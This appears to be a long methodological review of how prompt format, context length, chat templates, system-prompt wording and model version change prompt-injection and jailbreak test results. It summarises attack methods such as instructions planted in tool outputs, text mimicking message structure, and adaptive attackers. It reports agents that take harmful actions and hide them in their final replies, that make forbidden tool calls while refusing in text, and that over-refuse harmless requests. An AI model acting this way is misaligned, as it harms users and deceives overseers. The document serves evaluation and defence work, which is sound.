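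For an agent, position can mean the number of tools it has called before it reads the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) measures attack success at each depth d by planting the instruction in the output of the d-th tool, using the same 20 scenarios at every depth. An attack counts as successful only if the attacker's target text appears in the agent's tool calls. A later injection leaves the agent fewer steps to act on it, so a lower success rate at greater depth would not by itself show that the agent had become more resistant. With 20 scenarios, each changed outcome moves the rate by 5 percentage points.

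### Why length and position might matter

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that distance is part of the explanation. When padding comes after the task, the agent has to connect its next action to instructions that may be 100K tokens back, and models may see few such long connections in training. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task.

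These results do not separate the effects of distance and recency. Moving the padding to the end puts the task further back, but it also makes random tokens the last thing the model reads. An evaluator could separate the two effects by keeping the task at a fixed distance and varying only the final few hundred tokens. Distance alone also cannot explain why refusals rose in one model and fell in another with the padding in the same place.

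A second proposed cause is that safety training uses mostly short conversations, so a refusal learned there may not carry over to a long input. The rankings in LongSafety are consistent with this, since Llama 3.1 8B was second safest of the eight open models without documents and second least safe with them. But Lu and colleagues did not examine what each model was trained on, and the relevance of the documents could also have caused the reversal. Hadeliya and colleagues could not vary the training because they tested finished models through hosted services. A direct test would be to train two copies of one open model on the same safety examples, with the examples lengthened for only one copy, and compare their refusals on harmful and harmless tasks at several input lengths.

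## Prompt structure: system prompts, message roles and formatting

The result of a security test can change even when the request and its length stay the same. The markers between messages, the wording of the system prompt, the role given to a retrieved document and the required answer format can all affect it.

### How a chat template builds one string

A chat application sends the model a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The common roles are system, user, assistant (the model itself) and tool (output from a program that the model called). The chat template joins the messages and inserts control tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure.

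Suppose a library's assistant can look up opening hours. A typical template would assemble these pieces in order:

| Piece of the string | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens the system's turn | Template |
| "Answer questions about the library." | Operator |
| Markers that end the system's turn and open the user's | Template |
| "When do you open on Sunday?" | User |
| Markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's | Template |
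| A call to the opening-hours tool | Model, on an earlier pass |
| Markers that end the assistant's turn and open the tool's | Template |
| "Sunday: 10:00 to 16:00" | Library's website |
| Markers that end the tool's turn and open the assistant's | Template |

The model continues from the last marker, and here it would probably give the opening time. In an injection test, the planted instruction would be in the website's text.

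Templates can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models built on Mistral 7B that use different markers. A template can also contain settings. In the format for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, the system message includes a line that sets the reasoning effort, and the operator's instructions go in a separate "developer" message. OpenAI's example also includes the current date, so a test that fills in the real date sends a slightly different prompt each day. In Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the example string ends with an empty reasoning block that is already closed. This in effect switches reasoning off, because the model can't continue inside the block.

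### What a missing or wrong template changes

A chat model learns to refuse mostly from conversations formatted in its own template. If a test omits the template's markers, a harmful request looks less like those conversations and more like ordinary text to continue. The test then measures how the model completes text, which may differ from how the chat product answers.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues measured the difference in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They sent 1,600 harmful prompts to Llama 3.2 3B with more and more of the template removed. They did the same with two copies that they had trained on harmless instructions to imitate a larger Llama model, a process known as distillation. These are the attack success rates:

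| Layout of the prompt | Original model | Copy trained without the template | Copy trained with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| No start or end markers | 16.4% | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| No role labels | 22.3% | 22.5% | 24.8% |
| Plain headings, no control tokens | 35.4% | 33.3% | 42.6% |

An evaluator who forgot the template would report that the original model complied about three times as often as it does in normal use. Removing only the start and end markers lowered the fine-tuned copies' compliance rates by 12 and 14 points, so a faulty template can also make a fine-tuned model look safer than it is.

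Smaller mistakes are harder to spot. If the final marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face. If the software adds start tokens that the template has already added, the duplicates can hurt performance. When a conversation ends with an assistant message, Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline treats that message as unfinished and continues it. A test built from logged conversations could therefore measure how a model continues someone else's answer, as Kaya's stress test did on purpose.

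The benchmark software lm-evaluation-harness has separate options for applying the chat template and adding a system prompt (*chat templates*), so an evaluator can set one and forget the other. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that inference programs can also render the same template differently. The safest check is to save the final prompt string and compare it with the developer's example.

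Older models may have no example of the template to compare with. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) looked at eight open models and found that the papers for only four of them described the training template. Five of the eight had a template configuration in their Hugging Face upload.

### Why role labels are learned conventions

The markers that separate roles in a prompt are tokens like any others, and the model processes them in the same calculation as the text between them. They affect the reply only because training taught the model to treat them in a certain way. Nothing enforces the separation the way an operating system can stop one program from reading another's memory.

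The labels also reveal less about who wrote the text than they seem to. The application assigns them, and OpenAI (2024) described the user role both as input from people and as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to supply. A web page supplied this way would carry the same label as the user's own request. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes agent software that moves untrusted text to a higher instruction level. If a product doesn't put documents in tool messages, an injection test that does would miss this problem.

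Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The style of the text was enough to produce the internal pattern that the markers normally produce.

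A classifier can detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, so these percentages alone would not show that style affects behaviour. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 injection attempts on agents and found that attack success correlated strongly with the confusion about roles that the classifier measured. It was 2% in the group with the least confusion and 70% in the group with the most. The markers still matter, since Llama 3.2 3B's refusals changed a great deal without them. The model seems to use the markers as one cue among several, and an attacker can supply some of the others.

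### System prompt wording and access to tools

If a tester sets no system prompt, the model's default template may still add one. In Budathoki and colleagues' examples, the prompt string for Qwen 2.5 contains a short system message that names the model and calls it a helpful assistant, while the string for Gemma 2 has no system turn. Larsen set no system prompt but kept the default templates, so Qwen 2.5 probably still received a system message in those tests.

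Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested the wording directly. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, such as medicine, finance and law, and asked for data that the models were not supposed to access. Some requests were plain and others used known jailbreak techniques. Every request ran with three system prompts that differed only in their last lines. The neutral version added nothing, the safety-reinforced version told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and the tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and often. A program checked each run for forbidden tool calls. These are the shares of runs without one:

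| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Each percentage comes from about 750 runs and has a margin of error of 2 to 4 points, so the differences between the neutral and safety-reinforced prompts are far too large to be noise. All six models improved with the safety-reinforced wording. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 with only one of these prompts could have called it fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on which one they used.

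Much of Claude's lead comes from using tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, and those runs automatically count as safe. Only about 6 of its 80 points came from runs in which it used a tool and avoided the forbidden ones. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe in only 11% to 24%. DeepSeek's improvement under the tool-encouraging prompt has a similar cause, because the share of its runs without a tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouraging tool use had that effect.

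A cautious prompt could also stop a model from doing legitimate work. The study checks its harmless control tasks only for forbidden calls, so a model that never used its tools would pass them. An operator who copies the safety-reinforced wording should therefore also count completed tasks.

A refusal in text did not reliably mean that the model had avoided forbidden tool calls. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The rate across all its runs with that prompt was about 84%, so a refusal was almost no evidence of whether it had made the call. Claude's refusals were more informative, since it had made a forbidden call in 7.2% of the runs in which it refused, compared with about 26% of all runs.

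Some of these models may have fetched the data and then refused to give it to the user. That is better than disclosing it, but in a real system the query would already have run. A refusal test that checks only the final reply would count all 211 runs as safe.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted these calls about as often as before, but with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. Unlike role labels and system prompts, such software doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

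Giving a model tools may itself change whether it refuses. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an earlier test by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model had refused in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the tools were not the only difference. A cleaner test would send identical requests with and without the tool descriptions. The *Mind the GAP* results date from February 2026, use a single temperature of 0.3, and include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

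### Required output format and delimiters

Evaluators often ask for answers in a fixed format so that a script can read them. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much the choice of format affects accuracy in ordinary question answering, not safety. Four models answered questions from seven public benchmarks, with each question presented in five "wrappers" (the instructions and layout around it). The wrappers asked for the answer alone, JSON (a strict data format), labelled fields, labelled fields between delimiters, or reasoning followed by an answer. With 200 questions per benchmark and five random seeds, this came to 140,000 replies.

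For each model and task, the index is

FSI = A_best − A_worst

where A_best is the model's accuracy with the wrapper that suits it best and A_worst its accuracy with the one that suits it least. Averaged over the seven tasks, the index was 76.3 points for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma 2 9B, 22.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 72B. A range is never negative, so noise alone makes it larger than zero. If all five wrappers had a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 independent replies each, chance would typically separate the best from the worst by about 3 points. Qwen's result is therefore consistent with no effect at all.

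Most of the large gaps came from answers that the script could not read. When Mehta asked Phi-4 for JSON, 85.3% of its replies began with formatting marks that the instructions had forbidden. The script could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across models and tasks, a 10-point drop in readable answers was associated with a drop of about 8 points in accuracy. Mehta also capped replies at 24 tokens, which probably added to the problem because a model asked to reason first could run out of tokens before answering.

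Fields with delimiters gave the best accuracy in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and task, more than any other format. They are hardly a safe default, though, because they came first in fewer than half the cases.

A security test can go wrong in the same way if its script counts replies it can't read as refusals. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, but the script can read only one reply in ten. The reported compliance rate would be about 2%. Unreadable replies, like cut-off ones, need to be counted separately.

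Refusals may not vary with prompt format as much as accuracy does. Ulurmak and Kurban discuss earlier work by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 points. For safety evaluation, Ulurmak and Kurban call this kind of evidence "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

### Direct tests on harmful requests

The template experiment on Llama 3.2 3B directly tested the effect of prompt structure and found that it was large. Gringras also tested it directly, by comparing multiple-choice and open questions, but the scoring changed along with the format.

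In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) kept the layout fixed and varied the wording and language. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They then tested five models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 families on every form at temperature 0.

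No one form of the prompt produced the most unsafe replies in every model. The Chinese translation raised GPT-4o mini's unsafe-completion rate from 7.6% to 13.5%, while the indirect question lowered DeepSeek V3's from 18.9% to 6.8%. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant, and most of those six showed fewer unsafe replies.

Results for individual requests changed more than the averages. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe reply in at least one other form. Trying five forms gives a model five chances to fail, so the researchers also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. None of the 370 requests became unsafe on a repeat. The changes for those two models therefore came from the wording rather than from randomness in the server or the judge.

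Rewording also affected harmless prompts, 6% to 18% of which were answered in the original wording but refused in another form. Rewording seems to make the models less consistent in both directions. Someone who tested only harmful requests would mistake this inconsistency for a loss of safety.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested harmful requests wrapped in text that people had designed to get around refusals. The added text's average effect on attack success differed between models. According to the paper, its cumulative result compares ten attempts with the added text against one attempt without it, so some of the increase comes from trying more often.

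### Ranking instructions by source

To counter prompt injection, developers have tried to make models give more weight to role labels. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, so that they prefer the instruction from the more trusted role when two conflict. The system role ranked highest, followed by user and then tool. OpenAI has since added the developer role between system and user.

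Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions from the i-th role, starting with the most trusted. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A model can keep a code word private, as the system message instructs, and answer in French, as the user asks. If a web page then asks for the code word, the model ignores the request because it conflicts with the system message.

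The rule applies only when instructions conflict. If a recipe page contains an instruction to include the word "marigold" in the summary, and this contradicts no other instruction, the rule would allow the model to obey. *AutoPI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the model should treat everything in retrieved documents and tool results as inert data, so a summary that includes the word because of the page's instruction counts as a successful injection. Benchmark designers have to state which definition they use, because a model could follow its training correctly and still fail under the stricter one.

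Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on simple tasks in which a lower-ranking message conflicted with a higher-ranking rule. A second model wrote the lower-ranking message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 mini and revised it based on the result. A program rewarded GPT-5 mini for following the higher-ranking rule. Some tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential. Without those tasks in training, the model refused harmless requests considerably more often.

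Their results show that the message role carrying a rule affects how well the model follows it. On TensorTrust, a public set of attacks, the original GPT-5 mini followed its instructions 86% of the time when they were in the system message and 76% when they were in the developer message. After further training, the rates were 94% and 91%. When the system prompt included a written safety policy, the rate of unsafe replies was 6.6% for the original model and 0.7% for the trained one, so how much a system prompt helps depends partly on the model's training.

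### Marking untrusted text and ordering the prompt

Operators can also mark untrusted text themselves, for example by enclosing a document in delimiters and telling the model that everything between them is data. As with role labels, the model may ignore the delimiters, and an outsider may be able to imitate them. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed adding a learned role signal to the numbers that represent each token. Text on a web page can't forge that signal, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

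The order of instructions matters partly because it can decide which one applies. Guo and colleagues tell their monitor that a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Under that rule, if an application puts both the user's request and a retrieved document in a user message, an instruction planted at the end of the document could override the user's request.

Repeating the operator's instruction after the untrusted text is a common remedy, which Guo and colleagues credit to 2024 work by Hines and colleagues. It made the original GPT-5 mini more robust at a small cost in general ability. For the trained version, the extra defences they tried gave smaller gains at a higher cost, and some made it less robust. An operator who changes models should therefore test such a defence again. (In long inputs, the distance between instruction and data changes too.)

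### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks can make all these defences look better than they are. *AutoPI* notes that most published attack success rates still come from such sets, and that attackers who revise their attempts have repeatedly overturned the results. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers achieved almost 100% success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

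Guo and colleagues tested models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks, training raised the share that GPT-5 mini resisted from 44% to 100%. They then paid 127 people to attack the models on the conflict tasks, offering bonuses for success and letting them refine each attempt. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the trained model's replies. They averaged 33 attempts per task on the original model and 52 on the trained one, so the improvement is not due to less effort. Because the two tests used different tasks, the gap between the trained model's 0% failure rate on the fixed set and 11.7% against human attackers only partly reflects adaptation. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a perfect score on a fixed set as immunity.

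Changing the form of an attack can change the result even without an adaptive attacker. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) planted instructions in text that a simulated robot read from its surroundings. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ignored a plainly worded instruction in all 100 runs, but followed it in all 100 when the text imitated the structure of a message. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3n followed every version. A model that resists plainly worded injections may therefore still follow text that looks like part of the prompt's structure.

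Dorzhiev used one fixed text for each version of the attack and ran it at temperature 0. A hundred runs show how reliably a model reacts to that exact text, but they give little evidence about other texts of the same kind. The versions also differed in both wording and structure. A test with many instructions, each written once in plain language and once in the imitated form, would show how much of the effect comes from structure alone.

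## Model family, size and version on injection and refusal tests

Some models fail injection and refusal tests far more often than others, even with the same attacks. An evaluator choosing a model would like to predict its results from known traits such as its developer, size, general ability or release date.

### Why a few models cannot settle the question

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets, into structured records. They ran 3,000 attacks in all, planting instructions in the documents or at the end of the prompt.

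| Model | Developer | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | Open | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | Open | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba | Open | 89.7% |

(The paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in its methods and Sonnet 5 in its results.)

Watson and colleagues note that larger models from well-known AI companies were more robust. But the three weakest models are all small, have open weights and come from developers with no other model in the test. Size, openness and the developer's training methods are therefore confounded, and each explains the results equally well. Testing more small open models would not separate these explanations. It would be more informative to hold at least one factor fixed, for example by comparing two sizes from one generation, two versions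 of one product, or equally able models from different developers.

The average also depends on the mix of attacks. Instructions to falsify a fact succeeded 45% of the time on Claude Sonnet and 100% on GPT-4o, while instructions to ignore the original task succeeded 0% and 30% of the time, respectively.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models acting as agents. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of chats for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other Claude models were close to Opus, at 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5.

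A chat was one attempt at one scenario with one model. The participant read the agent's reply and decided whether to submit the attack for judging. Excluding duplicates, the competition produced 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The overall success rate was 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission.

Neither figure is the chance that a typical attack works, because participants chose their targets. Submitting small variations of a working attack could raise a model's rate, and spending days on one hard scenario could lower it. Uneven attention probably does not explain the large gaps between models, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models had 130 to 160 attackers each. Participants could also see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely can.

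Requiring the attack to stay hidden widened the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the final reply. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the chats with the harmful action passed that check, which implies an action rate of roughly 2%. Gemini's rate is therefore about 8 times Opus's for the action alone, but 17 times Opus's when the attack must also stay hidden. The same calculation gives action rates of about 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku, so part of Opus's lead over the smaller Claude models comes from its final replies.

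The organisers switched reasoning off for most models, including Opus and Sonnet, but not for Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Kimi K2. The ranking within the Claude family therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size or ability.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every compatible model to compare the models on identical attacks. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was now slightly better than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. A replay set made up mostly of attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost immune.

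### Ability and size as predictors

Across the 13 models, success per chat had a weak negative correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide (about −0.74 to 0.29), so the data are consistent with ability protecting models strongly or not at all.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a model's family and training matter more. They point to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Part of that gap arises because Kimi K2 cannot read images and so was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini's rate was highest, at 16.2%. Gemini's rate was still 8.9% in scenarios that used only text tools, so the gap probably wouldn't disappear if both models were tested on the same scenarios.

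Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, used fixed attacks instead of human attackers. They gave 19 models 40 long tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying software, and planted 56 kinds of malicious instruction in the files and program output that the agent would read. In 26,220 runs without added defences, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to a judge model and 15.4% according to a program that looked for concrete traces, such as a changed password file. These are results for six of the models:

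| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program | User's task completed, no attack | User's task completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |

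GPT-5 did worse than both the newer GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 was 13.7 points with the GPT-4o mini judge but only 6.2 with the grading program. GPT-4o mini agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

Among open models, the larger version was more robust in two of three same-generation pairs. Attack success fell from 29.9% for Llama 3.2 3B to 22.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18.7% to 13.8% between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Attack success rose from 20.9% to 25.7% between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, was −0.28, similar to the competition's result.

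Attack success correlated more closely with the number of steps a model took on the same tasks without an attack (r ≈ 0.50). A model that takes more steps may come across planted text more often. But among runs of the same model, the correlation was about zero, so some other difference between the models could explain the pattern.

The software around the model also affects test results. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% succeeded again. Some would have failed on a second try even in the original software, since a single success can be luck. The models most vulnerable in the original software were not always the most vulnerable in the commercial agents, so a ranking from one agent may not apply to another.

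### What a low attack success rate can mean

Attack success combines willingness and ability, just as the harmful-task score did on long inputs. If f is the share of runs in which the model tries to follow the planted instruction and a is its chance of finishing the action when it does, attack success is

A = f · a

A model that attempts the injected task in 40% of runs and completes 20% of those attempts has an attack success rate of 8%, the same as a model that attempts it in 10% of runs and completes 80% of those attempts. The first model is much less safe, because its low rate comes from inability to complete the task. If its successor attempts the task just as often but completes 80% of attempts, the rate will rise to 32%, which is one way a more capable version can do worse on an injection test.

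An evaluator can check whether a model is able to carry out the attacker's goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request. *AutoPI* does this for Qwen3.6-35B, with up to 50 tries per scenario, to estimate the highest attack success rate any attacker could reach. A failure can still mean the model refused, so the evaluator also has to read the replies.

A second check is whether the agent still finishes the user's task. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had an attack success rate of 8.4%. GPT-5-Nano completed almost as many tasks with an attack present as without one, but Haiku's completion rate fell by 22.4 percentage points. Haiku may have stopped work when it detected something suspicious, or the planted text may have caused it to make errors. In either case, an attacker could disrupt the agent without controlling it. The completion rates without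 an attack come from only 40 runs per model and have margins of error of up to 15 percentage points, so small changes are not meaningful.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models according to the judge, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. A spending limit cut off many of its runs, so the agent often stopped before it could finish either the user's task or the attacker's. Readers can see a sign of this problem in the 42.5% completion rate, but not in the attack success rate alone.

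However, a high task completion rate does not show that an agent is safe. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 26.3%. These rates add up to 120.6%, so both must have happened in at least 20.6% of runs, which is at least 78% of the successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the task. A useful report would count the runs in each of the four combinations of task completion and attack success.

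Low ability does not reliably protect a model either. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 13.8% of tasks under attack, but 29.9% of the attacks succeeded. The planted action was probably often easier than the task, because it could be a single command while the task took many steps.

No model refused outright in more than 1.0% of runs, so the models that resisted mostly ignored the planted text and kept working, or failed for some other reason.

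### When a newer version does worse

New versions often resist attacks better than older ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their successful attacks, and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to 14% of the attacks were in the set only because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which slightly favours the newer model. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would still be at least 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro's at most 19%.

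Results from three Claude models show that improvement is not guaranteed. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, sent each model 7,826 harmful requests using two kinds of automated jailbreak. In the first, an attacker model rewrote the request once to make it more persuasive. In the second, it searched through many rewrites, guided by the target's replies. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the reply as harmful.

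| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, both kinds pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attack success, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attack success, search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

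Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, had the highest pooled rate, three times that of Fable 5. Much of Fable 5's advantage against search came from not replying. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the two older models had nearly the same rate. On persuasion, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 remained large, so a lower reply rate cannot explain it.

However, Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 than on the other two models, and argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both kinds of attack about equally. This is doubtful because a single persuasive rewrite depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can make up for weak writing with more tries. A better attacker could therefore raise the persuasion rate more. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle this. Until then, the evidence only suggests that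 Fable 5.1 is worse, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 does worse also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. If two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly worse, at 9.91% against 9.75%. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is three times as high, at 4.11% against 1.37%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every voting rule.

Some results improved even though the pooled rate got worse. Under search attacks, the success rate on requests related to child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity requests, both Fable models stayed near 1% or below while Opus 4.8 reached 9.24%, perhaps because of the Fable models' extra safeguards. Resistance to injection also improved, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's own tests. An operator mainly concerned about planted instructions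 could therefore have good reason to upgrade even if jailbreaks had become easier.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Safeguards that keep a model's jailbreak rate low may also block legitimate users. Fable 5 left 43.9% of Franco's attempts unanswered, but all of those requests were harmful, so the figure does not measure how often the model turns away harmless ones. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That rate describes ordinary use and includes justified blocks. Refusal rates can be much higher on harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, as they were in Jordan's FalseReject tests.

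Anthropic later adjusted the safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to act than those on Opus 5. The adjustment may be one reason Fable 5.1 replied to more of Franco's attempts. If so, it made the product more useful to legitimate users but also raised its measured jailbreak rate.

Two other Anthropic updates changed refusal rates in opposite directions. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, among the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those that can serve defence or attack). Anthropic ran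 those Opus 5.5 tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

A change in how readily the model refuses could produce either pattern on its own. Checking this with d′ and c would require refusal rates for both malicious and harmless requests from the same model and settings. A test of malicious requests alone would rank Sonnet 5 above Sonnet 4.6 but would not measure the extra refusals of harmless requests.

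### Adaptive attacks and current models

The difference between two models can be much larger against an attacker who adapts than against a fixed attack. The standard attack supplied with AgentDojo, a test of tool-using agents, succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios for Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5. *AutoPI* revised its attacks after each failure, for up to 601 attempts per scenario. Its most successful strategy reached 68.2% for Qwen and 6.2% for Haiku. An attacker trained in advance with reinforcement learning reached 84.1% for Qwen and 5.2% for Haiku.

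Haiku's result rose only from 4 to 6 of 97 scenarios, too few to estimate its true rate precisely. Because the adaptive strategies start with the standard attack, their rates could only stay the same or rise. Still, the difference between the models is far too large to be chance. It doesn't show which property of Haiku is responsible, since the two models differ in developer and training, and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off.

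In Anthropic's own tests, the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat, reporting on the model's system card, gives a rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

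Later Claude models do better. In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, though if the scenarios are independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 2.3%.

Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, but the card also says that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. *AutoPI* describes a related problem that Anthropic found in early versions of the model. Training them to recognise injections in tool results had made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A test that plants instructions only in tool results would have shown only an improvement from that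 training.

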